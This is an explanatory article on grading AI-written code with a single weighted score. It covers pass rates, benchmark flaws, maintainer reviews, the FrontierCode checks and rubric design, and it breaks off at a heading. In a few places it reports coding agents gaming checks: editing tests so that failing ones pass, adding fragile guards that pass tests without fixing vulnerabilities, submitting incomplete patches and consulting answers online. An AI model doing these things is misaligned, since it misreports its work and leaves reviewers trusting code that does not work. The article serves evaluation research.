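# Scoring AI-generated code on several criteria with one weighted number

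## What a weighted code score is and why passing tests is not enough

A weighted code score is a single number that grades a piece of software on several criteria. Its designer chooses the criteria, marks the code on each of them, and decides how much each mark counts towards the total. Universities mark essays and governments compare bids in the same way. Evaluators have usually scored AI-written code more simply, by counting the tests it passes. That count leaves out much of what determines whether a project will accept the code, and a weighted score is one attempt to include it.

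Most of this grading concerns changes to existing software. A project keeps its files in a repository. An AI system receives a task, such as a bug report, and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to those files. The project usually has a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run part of the code and compare the result with the expected one. It also has a build, the commands that turn the source files into something that runs. A build check is any pass-or-fail command that compiles the code, checks its types or lints it. Type checking catches errors such as passing text to a function that requires a number, and linting looks for formatting faults and suspicious patterns.

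On GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code, a contributor offers a patch by opening a pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the review process. Automated checks run the tests and the build, other people comment on the changes line by line, and the contributor revises the patch. Once the patch has the reviews and checks that the project requires, someone merges it into the main code. In open-source projects, this is done by a maintainer, who has the authority to accept changes and usually has to maintain them afterwards.

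### How the pass rate became the standard measure

Until about 2021, researchers mostly graded generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution. One common measure, BLEU, came from machine translation and counts the runs of words that two texts share. But programmers can write the same function in many ways, and a program can closely resemble the reference solution and still be wrong. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect solutions overlapped so heavily that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones. They instead ran the code on the tests in their benchmark, HumanEval, which has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A solution counts only if it passes all the tests for its problem. They argued that human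 developers also judge code by functional correctness.

A language model can give a different answer each time it attempts a problem, so the benchmark also needed a rule for scoring repeated attempts. Chen and colleagues adopted pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. With k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, the share of attempts that pass. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

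Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, applied the idea to real projects. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python repositories and kept 2,294 in which a merged patch resolved a reported issue and made at least one failing test pass. The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix. The benchmark then applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests: those that the fix should make pass, and a larger set (a median of 51) that checks whether existing functions still work. A task counts as resolved if every test passes, and the benchmark reports the percentage of tasks resolved. Claude 2, the best model at the time, resolved 1.96%.

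In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that software engineers had screened for fairness. Scores on it became standard in announcements of new models, and by early 2026 the best was 80.9%. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that AI labs use such scores to promote their models and companies use them to decide which tools to buy. The scores are appealing because tests run quickly, anyone can reuse them, and nobody has to debate subjective judgments of quality.

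Pass rates are sometimes wrong because the tests are bad. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or problem description in 59.4% of them. One test imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. The models had also seen some of the problems or solutions in training. OpenAI dropped the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some of these faults let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers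 who reviewed the tasks picked thin test coverage as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark.

Better tests could fix all of that, but they would still not measure whether the code is readable, whether it repeats something already in the project, or whether the documentation makes sense. When Jimenez and colleagues introduced their benchmark, they warned that tests alone could not guarantee reliable performance, because generated code was often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than code people write. In the examples they examined, the models' code solved exactly the given problem but did little to match the style of the surrounding code.

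### What reviewers found in patches that passed

In August 2025 METR's *Research Update* compared test results with a human reading of the same work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, took 18 tasks from two large repositories, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and 3 from the Python testing tool hypothesis. The projects' own developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The tasks came from an earlier experiment in which experienced developers had worked about 20% slower with AI tools than without them, a puzzling result given how well models were scoring on benchmarks. (That slowdown belongs to early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that a follow-up could not produce a reliable figure, mainly because more developers now decline to take part if it means working without AI.)

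Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks as an agent, meaning it could edit files and run commands on its own, but it did not see the tests. METR ran the tests that the human author had written for each task. Its staff then read one patch for each of 15 tasks and checked for five kinds of failure: wrong or missing core functionality, inadequate tests, inadequate documentation, formatting or typing problems, and other code quality faults. A patch counted as mergeable only if it had none of these.

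The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. None of the 15 patches was mergeable as it stood, including the four that passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three had linting, formatting or typing problems, and two had other quality faults. In one, the reviewers judged the core functionality wrong even though the patch passed the tests. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a test-passing patch mergeable, roughly a third of the time the original developer took to complete the whole task.

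One patch illustrates these failures. The task was to write a function that cuts a string at the boundaries between visible characters, so that an emoji made of several parts stays in one piece. The agent's function did the same job as the human's and passed thorough tests. But it was longer, ignored an existing function in the project that counts such characters, and added unnecessary type checks. The agent's own tests, documentation and formatting also fell short of the project's standards. METR estimated that the repair would take 15 minutes. That is not long for one patch, but someone has to spend the time on every patch, and a test-based score leaves it out.

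Four patches are very few to generalise from. The reviewers were also not maintainers of the projects, they knew that an AI had written the code, and both projects are mature, with stricter standards than most software has to meet. METR (2026) addressed some of these weaknesses in a larger study published in March 2026. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know the source of any given patch, although they may sometimes have guessed it. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, giving the main reason for the request.

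In the main analysis, maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. This would be unfair if the tests often failed good patches, but a side check suggests that they seldom did in this sample. Maintainers looked at 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid fix for only one issue.

Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions, so they would reject some patches no matter who wrote them. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 "golden patches", the original human solutions that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. About 85% of the golden patches were rated at least 80% of the way to mergeable, so most of the rejected ones came close. METR then divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

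After this adjustment, the maintainers' merge rate was still 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. This means maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for their own inconsistency. The 68% baseline comes from 47 patches, so it has a sampling error of about 7 points, which the published error margins leave out. The maintainers may also have recognised some golden patches, which would have raised the baseline and made the AI patches look worse. Neither problem seems large enough to remove the gap, but both make the exact figure of 24.2 points less reliable.

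The gap also varied widely between projects. According to METR's appendix, it was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. A single maintainer made every decision for pytest, so nobody can tell from these data how much of its gap reflects the project and how much reflects that person's standards. METR did rule out another source of distortion, because maintainers became neither harsher nor more lenient when they reviewed several models' patches for the same issue.

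The reasons for rejection matter more for the design of a score than the size of the gap. Maintainers sorted their rejections into core functionality (the patch does not fix the issue, or has bugs), breakage of other code (it damages something unrelated), and code quality (it is verbose, or ignores the project's conventions). The share of patches that maintainers would merge barely changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many attempts shifted from failing the tests to passing them and falling short only on quality. A maintainer would call that real progress, but a count of merges doesn't show it. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models in the sample.

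METR helped the AI patches by removing leftover debugging files before the review and telling maintainers to ignore missing tests. But the agents were at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises after review. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without automated linting or tests, so the August study is better evidence about build failures. The newest model in METR's maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old as of December 2026, so the gap could be quite different for current models.

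Later work on real pull requests suggests that the problem persists. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and 5,044 by people in the same repositories over the same period. The odds that a merged pull request later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work, so even a maintainer's approval misses some defects. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) looked at AI contributions that maintainers had flagged as low-value. The maintainers gave no reason for most of these flags, and the reasons they did give ranged from concrete ones, such as a failed build, to intuition ("looks AI to me"). Part of what maintainers do is therefore hard to write down, which makes it hard for a score to predict.

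Expert review is also slow and expensive, which is why tests became popular. The main substitute is an LLM judge, a language model that grades a patch against a written criterion. These judges can work well on narrow questions. Barnett used one to decide whether a later change really fixed an earlier pull request, and measured its agreement with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.78 between the judge and the humans, and 0.77 among the humans themselves. Whether a patch is readable is a vaguer question, and this result does not guarantee that a judge can answer it well.

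### The weighted mean

Tests, build commands, maintainers and LLM judges can between them supply a mark for each thing that matters about a patch. Something then has to turn the marks into a single number, and the most common tool is the weighted mean. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a coding benchmark, reports a weighted aggregate of this general sort. If a patch has the score s_i on criterion i, and that criterion has the weight w_i, the total is

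S = (sum of w_i s_i) / (sum of w_i)

The weighted score S is the sum of each score multiplied by its weight, divided by the sum of the weights. The scores need a common scale, usually 0 to 1 with 1 as the best, and the weights must not be negative. Only the proportions of the weights matter, so 10, 5, 3 and 2 give the same result as 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. When the weights add up to 1, as in the second set, S is just the sum of the products. When the weights are equal, S is the ordinary average.

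This example scores three invented patches for the same task on four criteria. Correctness is the share of the task's tests that pass. Quality is a reviewer's grade for readability, design and fit with the project's conventions. Scope measures whether the patch changes what the task needs and nothing else. Build is 1 if the project's build check succeeds and 0 if it fails.

| Patch | Correctness | Quality | Scope | Build |
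|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |

Patch A passes every test, but it is hard to read and changes code it didn't need to change. Patch B is clean and changes only what it needs to, but it fails a fifth of the tests. Patch C nearly meets most of the criteria, but it fails the project's type check. Its tests still run, because in some languages a program can run even when its type annotations contradict each other. On a benchmark that counts only patches that pass every test, A resolves the task and the other two score zero.

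Suppose the designer gives correctness half of the total weight, quality 0.25, scope 0.15 and build 0.10:

- A: 0.50 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.500 + 0.100 + 0.075 + 0.100 = 0.775
- B: 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 1.0 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.400 + 0.225 + 0.150 + 0.100 = 0.875
- C: 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 1.0 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.450 + 0.200 + 0.150 + 0.000 = 0.800

B wins and A, the only patch that passes all the tests, comes last. A designer who thinks that working code matters far more than tidy code might prefer weights of 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05:

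- A: 0.80 × 1.0 + 0.10 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.800 + 0.040 + 0.025 + 0.050 = 0.915
- B: 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.640 + 0.090 + 0.050 + 0.050 = 0.830
- C: 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.720 + 0.080 + 0.050 + 0.000 = 0.850

A now ranks first and B last, although only the weights have changed. A scores 0.2 higher than B on correctness and 0.5 lower on both quality and scope. Under the original weights, A gains 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10 on correctness and loses 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.20 on quality and scope, so it finishes 0.10 behind B. Under the new weights, it gains 0.16 and loses only 0.075, so it finishes 0.085 ahead.

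Many projects would refuse to merge patch C until it passes the type check. It still finishes second under both sets of weights, ahead of A under one and B under the other, because its good marks on other items make up for the zero. Some benchmarks prevent this with a gate, an item whose failure sets the whole score to zero.

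## Choosing what to check and how to check it

Before weighting the criteria, a designer has to define each one and decide what evidence would show whether the code meets it. Someone reviewing a patch would ask whether it builds, whether it works, whether it breaks anything else, whether its tests would catch the bug, whether it stays in scope, and whether it is well written. That order makes sense for automatic grading too, because the early questions take little work to answer and a patch that fails them may not be worth reading.

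Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built its FrontierCode benchmark around these six questions. As Lu, Pan and colleagues explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), more than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent receives a short description and the project's guidelines on testing, linting and style. It has to infer the rest, as a human contributor would. The maintainers can choose from six kinds of check:

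| Kind of check | What happens | The patch passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Injected tests | The benchmark copies its own test files into the repository, runs them and removes them | All the tests pass |
| Shell command | The benchmark runs a command, such as the build | The command reports success |
| Agent's tests on the old code | The benchmark runs the tests that the agent wrote on the code from before the fix | The tests fail |
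| Adapted tests | A language model adjusts the tests or the code to fit the agent's design, then the tests run | The adapted tests pass |
| Scope limits | The benchmark compares the files, size and location of the changes with set limits | The changes are within the limits |
| LLM judge | A language model reads the patch against a written criterion | Its score reaches a threshold |

All six look at the finished patch, so they can't show whether the agent found the solution online. Version 1.1 added a rule for this. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run gets zero if Cognition flags it for unfair internet use, such as consulting a source that contains the answer.

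### Does it build?

A project's build, lint and style commands are the easiest checks to score, because each command returns a number called an exit code when it finishes, and by convention 0 means success. FrontierCode runs these commands and passes the patch on each one that returns 0. Some projects have tools that correct formatting instead of reporting errors. In one FrontierCode task, the agent must run `make` and confirm that it changes nothing, since any change means the code was badly formatted. A grader can run the same command on the submitted patch and fail the patch if any file changes.

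A command can fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. Most builds depend on outside libraries, and a new version of one can break code that compiled a month earlier. Flaky tests can also pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), an update to a benchmark of long programming tasks, fixed this kind of dependency drift, removed flaky tests and moved the grading to a clean, isolated environment. The overall pass rates and the order of the models changed little, so the faults had probably not distorted that leaderboard much, but such faults can still make the result for a single task wrong.

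The simplest way to catch a faulty check is to run every command on the original code, and again with a known good solution, before grading any agent. If the linter reports 30 errors on the original code, an agent can reach exit code 0 only by fixing code unrelated to the task. In that case, the check should count only new errors.

### Does it work?

Injected tests are the standard evidence here. The agent never sees them, so it can't edit them or write code that works only on their inputs. Lu and colleagues distinguish between false positives, where the tests accept a wrong solution, and false negatives, where they reject a correct one.

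False negatives often come from tests that require a name or an error message the task never mentioned, as in OpenAI's audit. The problem is worse in compiled languages. If a test file calls one function that the agent has named differently, the compiler rejects the whole file and every test in it fails.

FrontierCode's adapted tests are meant to solve this. Cognition built a tool called mutagent, in which a language model makes small edits to the tests or the application code so that the two fit together. Suppose the hidden tests call `parse_range` but the agent named its function `read_range`. The model changes the name, and the test still checks for the same output. The model only translates, and an ordinary test determines whether the patch works. This division of labour is sensible, but a careless edit could remove the one assertion that the patch would have failed, or repair a bug in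 the code. Running the adapted tests on the old code, where they should still fail, would catch some of these mistakes, and a person can inspect the edits.

False positives are harder to notice, because a wrong patch that passes looks just like a right one. Logic bugs, where software breaks the implicit rules of how it should behave, are especially likely to be missed. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a web shop that applies a discount twice does not crash, so only a test that contains the right total will catch the bug.

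Tests can also repeat mistakes in the solution their author had in mind. When Cognition audited the tasks for FrontierCode 2.0, reviewers frequently found subtle edge cases in the merged fixes. The benchmark's reference solution now differs from the merged pull request in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in the first version. Not every difference is necessarily an error, but designers should examine a merged fix before deriving tests from it.

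### Does it break anything else?

The project's existing test suite gives most of the evidence, and FrontierCode runs it as another shell command. The grader should use the original test files, because an agent can make a failing test pass by editing it. If the task requires a change in old behaviour, some old tests ought to fail, and the designer has to update or remove them beforehand.

These tests also need an item separate from the tests of the fix. If a task has 51 tests of existing behaviour and 3 tests of the fix, an agent that changes nothing passes 51 of the 54, so a correctness item defined as the share of all tests passed would give it 0.94. The correctness item should count only the 3 tests that the fix has to turn from failing to passing. The other 51 can form a separate yes-or-no item, which a patch passes only if all 51 pass.

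Passing the existing regression tests is fairly weak evidence that code is correct. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) used mutation testing, which plants small artificial bugs in code to measure how many the tests catch. They planted 1,962 bugs in code that agents had already fixed, across 271 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's own tests for each task caught 77.1% of the bugs, while the existing regression tests that they compared with the agents' new tests caught 45.6%.

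### Would the submitted tests catch the bug?

Maintainers usually want a fix to come with a test, so that the bug can't return unnoticed, but agents often write tests that pass without testing much. FrontierCode therefore runs the agent's tests on the original, broken code, where they have to fail, because a new test that passes there would not have detected the bug. Lu and colleagues call this a reverse-classical test.

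A test that always fails would meet the condition of failing on the old code, so the test must also pass on the patched code. When the task is to add a function, almost any test that calls the function, even a poor one, will fail on the old code because the function is missing. The check therefore works best for bug fixes. It does not suit changes that should leave behaviour alone, such as making a function faster, because a good test of those passes both before and after the change.

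Mutation testing is slower, but it measures how many planted bugs the tests catch. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, the tests that agents added caught 68.1% of the planted bugs, compared with 45.6% for the regression tests. They also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed, or 5.2% of the total. These results are better than METR's August 2025 review would suggest, but the experiment used newer models, and METR's reviewers judged the agent's tests by the standards of two demanding projects.

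### Does it stay in scope?

A patch that fixes a bug and also reorganises three unrelated files takes longer to review and can introduce new faults. FrontierCode has three kinds of limit for this:

- File rules list the files that a patch may change, must leave alone or must delete.
- Size rules limit the number of changed lines, the net growth of the code or the number of files.
- Semantic rules use a language model to judge where a change falls or what kind of change it is, for example whether it stays inside one function.

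The reference solution is the obvious starting point for a size limit. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) divides the number of files, lines or functions changed by the agent's patch by the number changed by the reference, then takes the base-10 logarithm. If the reference changes 40 lines, a patch of 80 lines scores 0.30 and a patch of 20 lines scores −0.30, so twice the size and half the size are equally far from zero. A score of zero means that the counts match, but the two patches may still change different files or follow different designs.

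The reference is also only one valid solution, so rules built around it can be too strict. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had language models explore a repository and write a rubric for each task, then used the rubrics to grade the original human patches, all of which pass the tests. These patches did well overall but repeatedly lost points on the items about file changes, because the rubrics were sometimes stricter than the developers had been about where and how widely to edit.

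A limit on total lines changed can also penalize agents for writing the tests that another item requires. Goel and colleagues examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 models and found that on SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. Tests made up 61% of the extra edits and documentation 13%, and outside the test files the ratio was only 1.09. But the mix depends on the tasks. On DeepSWE, where agents mostly build larger features, 58% of the extra edits were code.

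Goel and colleagues tried to measure directly whether each change in a patch was needed. They divided every patch into blocks, reverted one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. On SWE-bench Verified, they counted an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch as unneeded. The method was also much better than block size at identifying code in places the developer had not touched. Its AUROC was 0.718, compared with 0.478 for block size, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

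But tests check only some of what code is meant to do. By the same method, 33% of the code blocks in the developers' own patches counted as unneeded. Of the agents' unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues examined further, 89% did change the program's behaviour, for instance by handling an error on a nearby input. A stricter version of the check, which also compared behaviour with the developer's patch, cut the developers' figure to 3%. Agents had 2.3 percentage points less unneeded code than developers under the tests alone, but 4.5 points more under the stricter check, which favours developers because their patch is part of the standard. Reverting and retesting can therefore find blocks that deserve a second look, but automatically deducting points for all of them would penalise some careful programming.

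A designer can avoid many of these problems by leaving tests, documentation and generated files out of the line count. The designer can also forbid changes to specific files that a patch has no reason to touch, instead of permitting only the files in the reference solution. The size limit should be based on more than one valid fix. If the reference changes 40 lines and another sound design needs 90, a limit of 50 rejects a good patch, while a limit of 150 allows both and still stops an agent from rewriting the module. Where larger fixes are plausible, a judge can review any patch over the limit and decide whether the task needed the extra code.

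Upper limits have a more basic weakness, because a patch can satisfy all of them by doing nothing. With the first set of weights used for patches A, B and C, an empty patch would score 0.15 for scope and 0.10 for the build, a quarter of the total. Raghavendra and colleagues similarly found that real patches that failed the tests often still scored well on integrity, a group of items that prohibit things like weakening tests or renaming code in bulk.

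The more common problem is an incomplete patch. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two AI models repair six serious security vulnerabilities. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code paths, or added a fragile guard that let the code pass the tests without fixing the cause. Such a patch can be small and tidy, so a scope check may well score it higher than a complete fix that has to edit every vulnerable path.

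FrontierCode 2.0 counters this with what Cognition calls thoroughness criteria. If the prompt describes a bug in one code path and the same bug exists in a sibling path, the patch has to fix both. These criteria can conflict with the scope limits, so the designer needs to confirm that a single patch can satisfy both. The designer can also award marks for scope only after a patch passes the functional tests. That removes the reward for an empty patch, but it helps with incomplete ones only if the tests cover the missing part.

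### Is it well written?

One FrontierCode task shows how code can behave correctly and still be badly designed. It comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings from many places in its code. The agent must write one function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, the output channel for errors and warnings. It must then use this function for every warning in the project.

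Some of the warnings are several lines long, and the rubric requires the whole message to go through `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to standard error with `std::cerr`. The user sees the same text either way, so a test that compares the output can't detect the difference. If a maintainer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go to the file, and the rest would still appear on the screen.

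The requirement is a blocker, so the patch loses its entire score in FrontierCode. The penalty may seem harsh for a fault that is quick to fix, but the check itself is reasonable. The task asked the agent to encapsulate all warning logs, and a careful contributor could infer that this includes the later lines.

The same task is a good test of a scope limit. A complete patch has to edit every file that prints a warning. An agent that converts only half of them will change fewer files and lines, so it will look more disciplined if the grader considers only the limit.

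Quality items work better when they refer to the specific project. In the experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, when a model wrote a rubric from the task description alone, one item was whether a patch changed "the kbd role implementation file". With access to the repository, the model named the class and the file. The researchers used the rubrics to pick the best of 16 attempts at each task. Picks based on rubrics written without repository access passed the tests less often, by 4.0 percentage points for one coding model and 1.4 for another.

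Specific items can also be too narrow, as when an item names a class and may reject a good fix made somewhere else. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, and had GPT-5 classify the failed items by usefulness. It rated 54% as useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% over-specified the fix, repeated another item or conflicted with the task. These figures are only a rough guide because a language model classified the items. Where possible, an item should describe the property that matters (for example, that the whole warning goes through one function) and leave the implementation open.

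### When to use a script and when to use a judge

Lu and colleagues prefer deterministic checks wherever possible. These are scripts that give the same answer every time they run on the same patch in the same environment. They use a language model to judge softer qualities such as readability, idiomatic code and fit with the project's architecture. This seems right, because a script takes little compute, anyone can rerun it, and a developer whose patch fails can see exactly why. A language model can give different answers about the same patch, and its reliability needs measuring before anyone depends on it.

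Scripts should therefore check builds, tests, forbidden files and line counts, as well as any style rule that a linter can express. A judge is necessary when there are too many acceptable forms to list in advance. In the `LOG_WARNING()` task, a script could search for `std::cerr` on the line after a call to the function, and would catch Claude's version. But it would miss a patch that reached the same stream under another name, and it might flag an unrelated error message on that line. A judge can read the lines and tell whether they belong to one warning.

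A model can also prepare the evidence while a program makes the decision. Mutagent works this way, and so did the stricter check by Goel and colleagues, in which a model wrote inputs for the changed code and the researchers ran the code on them with and without each block. The model can still write poor inputs, but other people can inspect and rerun them.

### Charging one fault twice

Checks that look separate can respond to the same fault. The clearest case is a build failure in a compiled language. If the code does not compile, no test can run, so the patch loses the marks for the build and all the marks for correctness too. Suppose an otherwise perfect fix lacks one line that imports a library. With the same weights as before, the score changes as follows when someone adds the line:

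| Item | Weight | As submitted | With the line added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.50 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Quality | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Scope | 0.15 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Build | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | **0.35** | **0.95** |

The missing line lowers the score by 0.60, although the designer gave the build a weight of only 0.10. The patch loses 0.50 on the tests and another 0.10 on the build for the same fault. If existing behaviour is a separate item, the patch loses those marks too. The build item also adds very little information in this setting, because any patch that passes even one test must have compiled and so receives the same 0.10.

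One remedy is to make the build a precondition that carries no marks. The grader runs it first, and a patch that fails scores zero without further checks. Dividing each of the other three weights by 0.90 makes them add up to 1 again, at about 0.56, 0.28 and 0.17, and the repaired patch scores 0.85 / 0.90 = 0.94. The other remedy is to drop the build item and rely on the tests to catch the failure. The patch as submitted then scores 0.35 / 0.90 = 0.39, which counts the fault once but still gives a fair number of marks to a program that doesn't run. The precondition is better for predicting whether a project would accept the patch, while dropping the item makes more sense when the designer wants to give credit for a nearly finished attempt.

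Neither remedy is needed for a type check or a linter in a language like Python, where the tests run even if those checks fail. In the earlier example, Patch C failed its type check but passed 90% of its tests, so the build item added information that the tests didn't provide.

Overlap is harder to see among written items. In the rubrics by Raghavendra and colleagues, the items on file changes require edits to be minimal and local, while the integrity items prohibit broad refactors and mass renames. An agent that renames a variable throughout the project can fail an item of each kind. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3, so the agent could lose up to 6 points for a single rename.

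A designer can look for faults that are counted twice by taking faults from real patches and listing every item each one would fail. Two items count the same fault if one repair would restore both marks. If undoing a rename would do that, for example, the rename belongs under only one of the items, and the wording of the other should exclude it. Items that tend to fail together may still cover separate faults, since a weak patch may have both poor tests and poor documentation.

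## Making each item yes-or-no or graded

Each item must produce a number between 0 and 1 for the weighted mean. A binary item scores 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if it doesn't. A graded item has several levels, such as 0 to 4, and the grader divides the level awarded by the highest level to get the score. Each level needs an anchor, a written description of what earns it, because otherwise graders may give the same patch different levels. Build commands already return yes or no, so the choice between binary and graded matters mostly for judgments by a person or a language model, and for test suites, which can be scored as a single pass or fail or as the fraction of tests passed.

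### One item written both ways

Suppose a project keeps customer records in a database. People load new records from files by hand, and a broken file often leaves the database half full. The task is to add an import command that either loads a whole file or changes nothing. The designer wants to grade whether the patch "handles errors well", a phrase that leaves a judge guessing. On a scale from 0 to 4, the anchors might be:

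| Level | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any problem crashes the command or lets bad records in |
| 1 | The command survives problems but hides them from the user |
| 2 | The command clearly reports a missing file, but not a malformed row |
| 3 | The command clearly reports both, but a failed import can leave some records behind |
| 4 | The command clearly reports both, and a failed import leaves the database unchanged |

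The same requirement as four binary items might be:

- Missing file: the command prints a message that names the file.
- Malformed row: the command prints a message with the correct line number.
- Failed import: the database is the same afterwards as it was before.
- Lost connection: the command reports that it can't reach the database.

A half-finished patch might correctly report missing files and malformed rows but leave the earlier records in the database when it reaches a bad row. If the connection drops, it might also hide the error and exit as if it had succeeded.

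The patch meets two of the four binary items, so with equal weights it scores 0.50. On the graded scale, its treatment of files matches the anchor for level 3, but the hidden connection error matches level 1. One judge might give it 0.75 and another 0.25. A third might compromise on level 2, although that anchor is wrong for a patch that reports malformed rows. The anchors put the faults in a fixed order that real patches often don't follow. Telling judges to pick the lowest anchor that applies would make them agree, but the patch would then get 0.25 for work that earns 0.50 on the binary items.

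Binary items also record more detail. Four of them allow five possible totals, the same as a 0 to 4 scale, but they have 16 possible combinations of results, and a developer can see which items failed. The total alone doesn't show this. A patch that met only the items on failed imports and lost connections would also score 0.50, even though it solved the problem that prompted the task. The designer would have to give the failed-import item more weight for the two patches to get different scores.

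The main drawback of binary items is that they treat a near miss as a complete failure. If the patch doesn't count the header row, every line number in its messages will be off by one, and it will get zero for malformed rows, the same as a patch that prints nothing. The designer can split the item in two, one for printing a line number and one for printing the right number, but after every split, one of the new items will still treat a smaller near miss as a complete failure.

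Some qualities, such as readability, are hard to split into yes-or-no items. Code can be slightly awkward or nearly impossible to follow, and most code is somewhere in between. A designer who replaces "readable" with "no function is longer than 50 lines" gets an item that reliably checks function length. An agent can pass it by cutting a long function in half at an arbitrary point. A graded item with a few well-written anchors is probably better for such qualities.

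### Rules for writing binary items

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, set out unusually specific rules for binary items. Their benchmark has 75 coding tasks in which a simulated user starts with a vague request and reveals the requirements bit by bit. To follow an agent's progress, the researchers had one language model turn each task's full instructions into a rubric, and another score every revision against it. The model that wrote the rubrics had these rules:

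- Each item is atomic, meaning it covers a single requirement, and earns either zero or its full weight.
- There is no partial credit within an item. To reward partial progress, the model has to split the goal into more items.
- Weights are positive integers that add up to exactly 100, with more for central behaviour that the user can see.
- Most tasks get 10 to 14 items, small bug fixes 6 to 9, and broad features up to 18, with no padding to reach a target.
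- Tests earn credit only if the task asks for them, and plans and explanations earn none.

Every item also states what counts as achieving it and what does not. One rubric, for a function that converts a duration such as "1h1m1s" into milliseconds, has 14 items. Reading a plain "60" as 60 seconds is worth 8 points, adding hours, minutes and seconds correctly is worth 12, and rejecting negative values is worth 8. A judge can settle each of these three by working out what the function returns for one or two inputs.

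Splitting also makes it easier to penalize the same fault twice. In the same rubric, a patch that adds the parts incorrectly would probably lose the 12 points for hours, minutes and seconds and another 7 for minutes and seconds alone.

A high progress score was also a poor sign of finished work. By the end of their sessions, GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had covered more than 90% of the task goals on average, but they resolved only about 19% to 27% of the tasks. Nearly all the solutions that passed the final checks had progress scores of at least 90%, but so did many that failed. Partial credit explains only part of this gap. The judge also read the code without running it, so it could credit a feature that looked complete but had a bug.

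### Partial credit for tests

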